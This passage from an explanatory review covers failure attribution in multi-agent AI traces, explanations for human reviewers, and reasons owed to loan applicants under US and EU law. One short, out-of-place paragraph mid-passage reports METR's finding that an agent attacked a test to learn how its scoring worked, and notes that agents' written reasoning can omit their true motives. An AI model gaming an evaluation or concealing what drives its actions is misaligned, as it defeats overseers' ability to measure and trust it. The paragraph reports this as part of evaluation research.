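Chaduvula and colleagues, several of whom work at the same Toronto institute as Zhu's team, compared the two styles of explanation. They began with an ordinary classification task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They ranked words by their contribution to the predictions, changed the inputs slightly, and measured how consistent the ranking stayed. The rankings scored 0.86 for a model that adds up word weights and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 means an identical order. These scores measure only stability, so a method that gave the same wrong ranking every time would score 1.

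They then collected traces from agents on two sets of tasks: 50 airline customer-service requests, such as rebooking a flight, and 33 research tasks on the web. A language model, GPT-5, read each trace and marked whether the agent had broken each of six rules, which the researchers call *rubrics*. The judge was not told whether the run had succeeded. For each rule, the researchers compared

$$P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{run failed}) \quad \text{with} \quad P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{run succeeded})$$

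The airline results were:

| Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% | 2.7 |
| Not keeping to a plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 1.6 |
| Actions that don't fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 1.5 |
| Not recovering from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 1.0 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.9 |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.7 |

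Inconsistent state tracking means the agent's picture of the situation no longer matches the facts, for example when it keeps using an outdated constraint. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The paper's abstract describes this 36-percentage-point difference as a 49% reduction in the chance of success, which is a relative figure.

The ratio of 2.7 comes from small counts. The flag appeared in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. (Elsewhere the paper counts 22 failures and 28 successes among the same 50 runs and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) If the flag were unrelated to the outcome, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers looked at six rules, which raises the odds that at least one would show such a split. The ratio of 0.9 on the web tasks is weak evidence either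 way, because only two runs succeeded. The paper also claims that choosing the wrong tool is decisive on web tasks because that flag appeared only in failed runs, but this claim relies on the same two successes.

Another weakness is that the paper doesn't compare the labels from its judge, GPT-5, with a person's. Withholding the outcome from the judge only partly guards against bias, because the outcome is easy to guess when a trace ends in confusion, and GPT-5 may then flag more inconsistencies.

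Even perfect labels would not show that the flagged errors caused the failures. A complicated request could both make the agent misunderstand the booking and make the task harder to complete, in which case correcting the misunderstanding would do little to help the agent succeed. The direct test would be to correct the agent's state in the flagged runs, continue from there and count how many now succeed. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method supports mainly correlational conclusions.

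To bring attribution back into the comparison, they trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and applied SHAP to it. Goal fit, state tracking and tool use were the most important. They correctly observe that this ranks kinds of mistake over many runs and can't locate the failure in a particular run. But the six flags contain no information about steps, so no method could have used them to locate a failure. The experiment also has no runs where the faulty step was already known, so it can't show that the rubrics find it. The paper's conclusion that traces reliably localise breakdowns where attribution fails is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

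The paper's proposal for a *minimal explanation packet* is useful whether or not one accepts its figures. The packet keeps an explanation together with the evidence for it and a check on its reliability. For the refused applicant, it would contain the statement that the document agent dropped a zero at step 3, copies of the payslip and the file, and the result of a rerun with the correct figure of 4,200.

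### Naming the agent and the step

To test whether a method can find the faulty step, researchers need failed runs in which people have already identified that step. Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used collection, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

The researchers then asked language models to do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. With GPT-4o, the best average accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and, using a different method, 14.2% for identifying the step. Reading the whole log at once was the best way to identify the agent but a poor way to find the step. On the shorter logs, it found the step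 less often than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

Those results date from 2025, and newer models do much better with equally simple prompts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several newer models on part of Who&When. On short traces, averaging nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 51%. On long traces, averaging 29 steps, both found it in 36% of cases, and the older Opus 4.8 in 39%. The long set seems to contain only 28 traces, so that difference would be a single trace.

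A more elaborate method, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has a language model link each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. The model marks suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and what later depended on it, and then picks the step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. They fetched the table at step 12, compared the rankings at step 16 and answered "five" at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table was right, but an agent had left out *Demon Slayer* at step 16. DeFA picked step 16, as the human annotators had. In the bank's trace, the same links would lead from the letter back through the refusal and the risk of 21% to the figure entered at step 3.

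Deng's team tested DeFA on Who&When, where the errors arose naturally, and on 300 text traces from Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers planted the errors. The figures below are for one model, GLM-5.2:

| Errors | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One prompt with the whole trace | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Natural | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Planted | One prompt with the whole trace | 67.4% | 69.7% |
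| Planted | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

With the same simple prompt, the same model finds the faulty step about four times as often when the error was planted as when it occurred naturally. A planted error may stand out from an otherwise sound run. Its label is also more certain, because the researchers know where they put the error, whereas a natural error's label is somebody's judgement. The two collections also come from different agent systems, so the planting may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the reason, a company shouldn't expect a reported accuracy of 80% to hold for its own failures.

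DeFA's advantage on natural errors shrinks if the engineer needs only the error's approximate location. When answers within three steps of the error counted as correct, DeFA succeeded in 71.7% of cases and the single prompt in 68.5%. But about two-thirds of Who&When's traces come from systems limited to ten steps, so a margin of three steps either way covers much of the run.

How accurate a diagnosis is also matters less than whether it leads to a repair, and Deng and colleagues have some direct evidence that DeFA's diagnoses do. They gave the diagnoses to an existing program that turns lessons from past runs into written guidance for an agent. On new tasks, the agent's accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with guidance from the program's usual version.

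### What the trace has to record

If the bank's log kept only what each agent wrote, the engineer would see that the document agent entered 420 but not the payslip text it had received. The engineer then couldn't tell whether the agent or the tool that opened the payslip dropped the zero, and the two faults need different repairs.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset, because its logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 natural failures with every input, tool result and configuration recorded. An AI agent that searched these full traces identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54%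 and 17%. Letting the investigating agent rerun the system from suspected steps raised its step accuracy from 30% to 33%. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gain from fuller records is more informative than the accuracy figures.

Even with full records, the investigating agent often failed to find errors whose symptoms appeared much later. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrating agent directs a fixed team of specialists, it found the decisive step in 52% of cases when that step came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. The lost zero is easier to find because it contradicts the correct figure one step earlier in the trace, whereas an unwise plan at step 1 leaves no such contradiction.

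### Why several steps can fairly take the blame

Two mistakes in the bank's trace could count as decisive, because correcting either one would have prevented the failure. The document agent entered the wrong income at step 3, and the checking agent didn't open the payslip at step 6. Under Who&When's rule, the document agent is responsible because its mistake came first. The checking agent is responsible under TraceElephant's rule, which doesn't count an early mistake as decisive while a later agent has the job of catching it. The failure is instead attributed to the step where the later agent should have caught the mistake.

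Both answers are reasonable, and they lead to different repairs. Correcting the document agent prevents this error, while correcting the checking agent would also catch wrong incomes from other sources. Rerunning the case can confirm that either repair would have worked, but it can't determine which agent was at fault. A method's scores on the two collections therefore aren't directly comparable.

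People disagree about which steps caused a failure even when they aren't using competing rules. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had caused the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of how to do the task. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame the decision to start by writing code, while another accepts that decision and blames a later mistake in the code. Some of it may come from differences in strictness, since each expert could mark as many steps as they liked.

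In and colleagues suggest ranking the steps by how many experts blame them and repairing the most widely blamed first. They used language models to produce similar rankings, counting how many of three attempts picked each step. On a scale where 1 means matching the experts' ranking, the best model scored 0.79 for automatically assembled teams of agents and 0.44 for the hand-built system. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13, respectively. Combining models from different companies worked better than repeating one model.

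They conclude that language models appeared weak at attribution in earlier tests mainly because those tests accepted only one right answer, but that can't be the whole explanation. On Who&When, newer models and methods have raised step accuracy to several times its earlier level while being scored against the same single answers, so much of the early weakness must have come from the models and prompts. The hand-built system's score of 0.44 also leaves much room for improvement. Still, a ranked list of suspect steps is more useful to an engineer than a single verdict, because the engineer can correct each suspect and repeat the run.

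### Inside the models that look for the error

When a model names the wrong step, it may have failed to recognise the error, or it may have represented the error internally and still given a different answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for the second possibility in seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). They ran each failed trace through a model, recorded the activation at the end of every step, and trained a probe to separate the decisive steps from the others. For a new trace, the probe's answer was the step it scored highest.

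The probes did much better than the models' own answers. For Qwen 7B, the largest of the seven models, the probe found the decisive step in 48% of short traces, close to what GPT-5.6 Terra achieved by answering, while the best of three prompts found it in 14%. On long traces, the probe found it in 29% and the best prompt in 7%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

The experiment doesn't fully support the name. The probe was trained on traces with the decisive step labelled, while the prompted model had no such training. A probe could score well by learning where in a run errors usually occur, or which agent usually makes them, without detecting any error. TraceElephant's figures suggest that this shortcut exists, because the decisive steps in Magentic-One, which also produced Who&When's long traces, are heavily concentrated near the start. The paper doesn't include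 a second probe that receives only each step's position and the agent's name, which would show how much of the score the shortcut explains.

The researchers also tried to get the information into the model's answer. They looked for *attention heads*, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to draw on, and chose those that focused most reliably on the decisive step in the training traces. They used a vote among these heads to select a step, then strengthened that step's signal in the heads that most affect the answer. This improved step accuracy over all three prompts for every model, on both short and long traces, though sometimes by only one trace. But for Qwen 7B on long traces, it halved agent accuracy, from 64% with the best prompt to 32%. The improvement in step accuracy shows that signals inside the model can be used to improve its answers. However, the researchers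 chose these heads using labelled traces too, so the heads may rely on the same shortcut.

METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, not stealing the answers. It considered caution appropriate because an agent's written reasoning can leave out what drove its actions.

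## Helping the people who use a prediction decide when to reject it

An engineer investigating a failed run can replay it as often as needed. An operator, such as a doctor or the bank's reviewer, usually has a few minutes to decide whether to accept or reject the prediction for one case. *Over-reliance* is the error of accepting a wrong prediction, as the bank's reviewer did in signing the refusal, and *under-reliance* is the error of rejecting a correct one.

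### Trust, satisfaction and agreement

How often a reviewer agrees with the system doesn't show how well the reviewer is doing. Suppose the bank's system recommends 100 decisions and 12 are wrong. A reviewer who approves all 100 corrects nothing. A second reviewer overturns exactly the 12 wrong decisions, and a third overturns 12 correct ones. The second and third both agree with the system 88% of the time, but the second leaves no wrong decisions and the third leaves 24.

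Ratings of trust and satisfaction have the same weakness. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge beer reviews with an AI's help. Of those who saw one kind of expert-written explanation, 70% rated the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Yet the explanations did not make people significantly more accurate. More trust is an improvement only if the model is accurate enough to justify it, and Microsoft's *Guideline 11*, which recommends offering explanations, warns that their mere presence raises trust and may cause over-reliance.

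Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a well-designed study in which researchers randomly assigned each of 118 people to see one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. A hospital couldn't tell from those scores whether the explanations would help its doctors make fewer mistakes.

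### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The researcher first specifies four things:

- the *state*, a fact that the operator doesn't know, such as whether the recommended decision is right;
- the *actions* available, such as signing or overturning it;
- the *payoff* of each action in each state;
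- the *signal*, all the information the operator has before acting.

The best average payoff that anyone could achieve with a signal *V* is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here *u(a, s)* is the payoff of action *a* in state *s*. For each possible signal *v*, an ideal operator picks the action with the highest average payoff, and the formula then averages over the signals. Real operators may do worse, so the value of an explanation to them has to come from an experiment:

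value of the explanation = average payoff with the prediction and the explanation − average payoff with the prediction alone

Suppose the bank's reviewer scores 1 for each correct final decision and 0 for each wrong one. A reviewer who sees only the recommendations does best by accepting them all, which gives 88 correct decisions per 100. Now suppose the screen adds "main reason: low income" to 20 refusals, 5 of which are wrong. The explanation is informative, because these refusals are wrong about twice as often as the average decision. But overturning all 20 would correct 5 decisions and make 15 correct ones wrong, so the reviewer still does best by accepting every recommendation, and the explanation does not improve the score. It would become useful only if leaving a wrong refusal in place were more than three times as bad as overturning a correct one.

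Suppose instead that the screen shows the recorded income beside the payslip. A perfect reviewer would correct the 5 decisions that are wrong because of a misread income, raising the number of correct decisions by 5 to 93. If real reviewers notice only 4 of these and mistakenly overturn one sound decision, the gain is 3. The value can also be negative, because a convincing reason might persuade reviewers who had been catching errors unaided to sign off on those errors.

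Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's prediction cannot help an ideal operator who already has both, because it contains no new information. Any benefit must come from helping real people use information they would otherwise have overlooked. The proof also clarifies how the two screens differ, since the attribution only restates the model's input, whereas the payslip shows whether that input was true. If the payslip is already in the file, showing it on the screen adds no new information in principle, but it makes the reviewer much more likely to look at it.

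The framework can also show how much room for improvement a task offers. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people do badly unaided, Guo and colleagues estimate that heat maps of important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and that randomly highlighted words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with what the heat maps explained.

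### Clinicians with sound and biased models

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect operators from a faulty model. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case.

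Each clinician was due to see two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. For 226 of the clinicians, the predictions came with heat maps of the X-rays. The other 231 saw the predictions alone. (A ninth patient came with advice from an imaginary colleague.)

| Help given | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points |
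|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice them. Most of the accuracy lost because of the biased predictions came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have.

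The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the 11.3-point loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't prove that they were useless. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left a substantial loss, and a clinician who ignored the biased model would presumably have stayed near 73%. Engineers also struggle to spot spurious cues in heat maps, even though they have more time and usually know more about models.

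The trial used a web survey, and its participants were fairly young (median age 34). Each saw only three biased cases, too few to learn much about how a model behaves. In a hospital, a doctor might come to distrust a model that kept diagnosing pneumonia in elderly patients, but patients would be at risk until then.

Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. The review of medical imaging describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the conditions came in that order, practice could account for some of the improvement.

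### Explanations compared with confidence scores

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people it helped. In one, people identified fake reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. An explanation that only made people accept the AI's answers more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them recognize its mistakes.

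They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation, which highlighted words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

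For the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Adding an explanation of the chosen answer gave 88%, and no type of explanation was significantly better than the confidence score on any task. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, the average combined two opposing effects, because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise its mistakes on that task.

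Bansal and colleagues had to adjust the raw confidence scores to make them *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be correct. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 with the highest confidence, but on only 18 of the other 25. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an answer, but not to reverse it, since 72% of the low-confidence answers were still right.

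The researchers tried to exploit this by also showing the evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Making operators suspicious doesn't help much if they can't find the right answer themselves. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the confidence score.

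Calibration covers only the model. The bank's predicted risk of 21% would be calibrated if about 21% of people who really earn 420 and have that credit score default. It would still be wrong for the refused applicant, and the reviewer could not tell that from the score.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. This last finding is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because experiments with and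 without explanations differ in other ways too.

The relative skill of people and the AI mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

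Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, including language models. The overall pattern is the same: people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

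This doesn't yet show that explanations from language models help operators catch mistakes. The analysis tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and it can't separate the effect of an explanation from other differences between experiments. Explanations that only made people more willing to accept the AI's answers would also produce larger gains where the AI outperformed them. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

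Results were also better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task, even compared with the better of the two working alone. This finding has the same limits, but it suggests that the bank could sensibly leave predicting defaults to the model and have the reviewer check the payslip. The reviewer is probably no better than the model at predicting defaults, but is better than the faulty software at reading a payslip.

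### Telling operators where the system fails

A developer can tell operators which kinds of case the model often gets wrong, instead of explaining each prediction. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the answers and a warning about the kinds of case where the AI did badly. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 cases in one weak area and 1 of 5 in another.

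In the bird task, warnings helped people correct the AI when it confused two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell the two apart unaided, but did worse when they saw the AI's answer without a warning. In the hotel review task, people who saw warnings were no more accurate in the AI's weak areas. The warning said that the AI was right only 20% of the time on reviews with many exclamation marks, so reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time, but participants evidently didn't do this consistently. In the satellite image task, people were already about 90% accurate alone, and neither form of help significantly improved overall accuracy.

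People with warnings were significantly more accurate overall than people working alone in the bird and hotel-review tasks, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw the AI without warnings. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Ratings of trust and helpfulness didn't differ significantly, even where people's use of the AI differed significantly.

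*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that automatically finds groups of similar cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, then uses a language model to describe each group. People learn these descriptions before they start work. This training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy pictures, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions. People did worse on the questions when they were shown recommendations about when to use the AI but had not received the training.

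A general warning may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI. A warning that the AI could make mistakes made them less likely to adopt its bias. Using an invented disease kept participants' existing knowledge from affecting the results, but doctors have such knowledge and might respond differently.

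A warning is most useful when the operator can act on it. A bank's reviewer who reads "This model is less accurate for self-employed applicants" has reason to doubt the prediction but still doesn't know what to decide. If the warning is "The software often misreads payslips in this layout", the reviewer knows to read the payslip.

Warnings about missing or stale inputs can be equally specific. Suppose the outside company last updated an applicant's credit score eight months ago, or the software filled in an average income because it couldn't open the payslip. The model would calculate the risk as if the figure were sound, and might do so with high confidence. The bank could show the reviewer the date of the score or mark the income as an estimate, and the reviewer could then request a current figure. None of the experiments described here tested such warnings. The bank would need to limit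 them to cases that could change a decision, because people start to ignore warnings that appear constantly.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help people make decisions when the explanations let them verify the AI's answer. This would account for many of the disappointing results. A heat map shows where a model's evidence came from, but a doctor still has to diagnose the patient. Mozannar and colleagues add that using an explanation to verify an answer may take more effort than it is worth.

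At the bank, a check is worth making if

wrong decisions prevented per application × cost of a wrong decision > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank 200. If an experienced loan officer decided every application again from the original documents, this might prevent all 12 wrong decisions per 100, which is worth 24 per application. If it costs 40 per application, the bank shouldn't do it for every one. Comparing the stated income with the payslip prevents only 5 wrong decisions per 100, worth 10 per application, but it might cost only 1 if the screen shows them side by side. If the reviewer has to find the payslip in another system and the check costs 12, it isn't worthwhile. A better display can therefore have value even if it adds no information.

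The evidence must include anything that counts against the answer as well as what supports it, and the operator must know enough to judge whether the answer is correct. Bansal and colleagues point out that when the most positive sentence in a review is highlighted, a reader might stop there and miss a negative ending. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote persuasive arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones, and these made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. A language model that writes a fluent justification for each answer could have the same effect. A link to the exact passage the model relied on would be more useful, if the operator can read the surrounding text.

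Guo and colleagues dispute that an explanation has to be verifiable to be useful. A warning that a model is unreliable can prompt people to use what they already know, even if it doesn't verify any particular answer. The woodpecker result supports them, because people corrected the AI although the warning didn't identify either bird. But the warning worked only because those people could tell the birds apart. When operators can't judge an answer from their own knowledge, as is probably true of the bank's reviewer when predicting defaults, the explanation has to give them evidence they can check.

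If a check is simple enough, the bank may not need a person to make it every time. A second program could read each payslip and send the reviewer only the files where its reading differs from the first program's. The reviewer would have fewer files to check and a specific question to answer about each one, but an error that both programs made would still get through.

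## Giving reasons to a person affected by a decision

The bank's reviewer can check the payslip before signing off on the decision, but the applicant learns about the decision only from the letter. A good letter can help the applicant understand the decision, spot an error in it, contest it, or get a different result next time.

Each of these requires different information. An applicant who wants to understand the refusal needs the main reasons for it. To spot an error, they need the facts the bank used, so they can check them against their own records. To contest the decision, they need to know which rule the bank applied and who can change the result. To do better next time, they need to know what change would be enough for approval. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), quotes the legal scholar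 Margot Kaminski on the general principle that a person's other rights determine what an explanation has to contain. For example, if people have a right to correct errors, the explanation has to let them see those errors.

### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies use counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the output, to give people reasons without revealing how a model works. To produce one, the bank would look for the cheapest change to the applicant's file that brings the predicted risk down to its limit:

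$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le 10\%$$

Here *x* is the file as the bank recorded it, *x'* is a changed version, *f(x')* is the model's predicted risk for that version, and *c* is the cost of the change. Wachter and her co-authors measured cost by adding up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each one by how much that input usually varies:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{MAD}_i}$$

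MAD is the median absolute deviation. Half of all applicants are within this distance of the median. Dividing by it puts money and credit-score points on a common scale.

Suppose the MAD is 900 for monthly income and 40 points for the credit score. The refused applicant has a recorded income of 420, a score 60 points below the reference, and a predicted risk of 21%. Either of these changes would bring the risk down to 10%:

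| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Income rises to 2,600 | 2,180/900 = 2.42 |
| Income rises to 1,500 and the score rises by 60 points | 1,080/900 + 60/40 = 2.70 |

The search returns the first change because its distance is smaller. If credit scores varied twice as much, the second change would have a distance of only 1.95 and the search would return that one instead, even though neither the applicant nor the model had changed. The distance depends on how much applicants differ from one another, so it is a poor measure of how hard a change would be for this applicant. Many people would find it easier to pay off a credit card than to multiply their income by six.

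### When the advice is useless or wrong

Researchers use the term *recourse* for a realistic way to get a better decision. A counterfactual can be correct about the model without offering recourse. If the bank's model used age, the smallest change that would reverse the decision might be for the applicant to become ten years younger. The bank can exclude such inputs from the search, but it then has to decide which of the remaining changes are realistic, which varies from person to person.

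Changing one input can also change others. Suppose an applicant takes a better-paid job to reach the required income. If the model counts months with the current employer, that number falls to zero and the risk may stay above 10%. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argued in 2021 that advice about recourse should therefore be based on a causal model of how one change leads to others. They are right in principle, but a bank rarely has such a model.

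The advice can also become outdated. The smallest change that would get the application approved brings the applicant exactly to the limit, so a small increase in predicted risk after the bank retrains its model would lead to another refusal. An applicant who spent a year following the advice would have good reason to feel cheated. The bank could recommend a slightly larger change, or promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

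Counterfactuals give the worst advice when the model has learned something wrong. The credit model in Chen, Lundberg and Lee's simulated lending chain treated a recent missed payment as a good sign, so a counterfactual from it could advise someone to miss a payment. This would help an engineer find the fault, but the bank shouldn't send it to a customer.

### Three letters to the refused applicant

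Counterfactuals are also generated as if the recorded data were true. The bank could send any of the three letters below to the applicant who earns 4,200 but whose income the software read as 420.

> We have refused your application because of insufficient income.

> We would have granted you the loan if your monthly income had been 2,180 higher.

> We refused your application because our model put your risk of default above our limit of 10%. The main reason was your income, which we recorded as 420 a month. Our software read this figure from the payslip you sent with your application. If it is wrong, you can send us the correct figure. A member of staff will compare it with the payslip and decide your application again.

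"Insufficient income" accurately describes what the model relied on, but gives the applicant nothing to check.

The letter with the counterfactual is also accurate, because 420 plus 2,180 is 2,600. But the applicant will add 2,180 to their actual income of 4,200 and conclude that the loan requires 6,380 a month. They may give up, or spend a year trying to earn money they don't need. If the bank stated the required total of 2,600 instead, the applicant would realise that something had gone wrong, but wouldn't know whether the bank had misread a document, mixed up two files or applied some other rule.

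The applicant can find the fault only from the letter that states the recorded income, and can do so in seconds. The bank still needs a model-level explanation to write that letter, because dozens of recorded values would be hard to check and it has to choose a few. Feature attribution is a reasonable way to choose them. The bank also has to store each value's source with the value.

For an applicant who really earns 420, this letter only confirms that the record is correct, and a counterfactual giving the required total would help more. The bank could provide both. Neither would satisfy someone who accepts the figures but considers the 10% limit unfair, but the letter at least gives the rule they object to.

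Replies to the letter would help the bank find errors that led to refusals, but not most of those that led to approvals. If the software adds a zero to an applicant's income and the bank approves a loan that the applicant can't afford, the applicant has little reason to complain, so the bank would still have to compare a sample of incomes with the payslips to find these errors.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy for people harmed by algorithms, who want somebody to act more than they want an explanation. This objection works well against the first two letters, but less well against the third, where the explanation is mainly a means of getting the bank to act.

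### Adverse-action notices in the United States

For decades, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to an *adverse-action notice*. The reasons in the notice must be "specific" and include the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally list no more than four reasons, often from a standard set.

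The bank therefore couldn't write only that the applicant's predicted risk was too high, but "insufficient income" would probably be enough. Regulation B's sample form has a box for "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and the official commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to state the recorded income, so a notice can meet the requirement without revealing the fault.

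The law does more to expose errors in the outside credit score. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the company that supplied it and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. These disclosures can help the applicant find a fault in the credit score, but not the misread payslip, which is a fault in a different component.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason by pointing to the complexity of its model. It also warned lenders that use post-hoc explanations to make sure these are accurate, which is a demand for faithfulness. In 2023, it stated that ticking the nearest box on the sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't describe the actual reason.

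The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so a lender should check that either circular is still in effect before relying on it. The regulation itself requires lenders to give specific principal reasons, whatever the status of the circulars.

### The GDPR and two court rulings

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company bases "solely" on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can generally give their view, contest the result, and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

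Lawyers argued for years about whether this gives people a right to an explanation. The words "obtain an explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. It was also unclear which decisions count as solely automated, since a company can easily have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice settled much of this.

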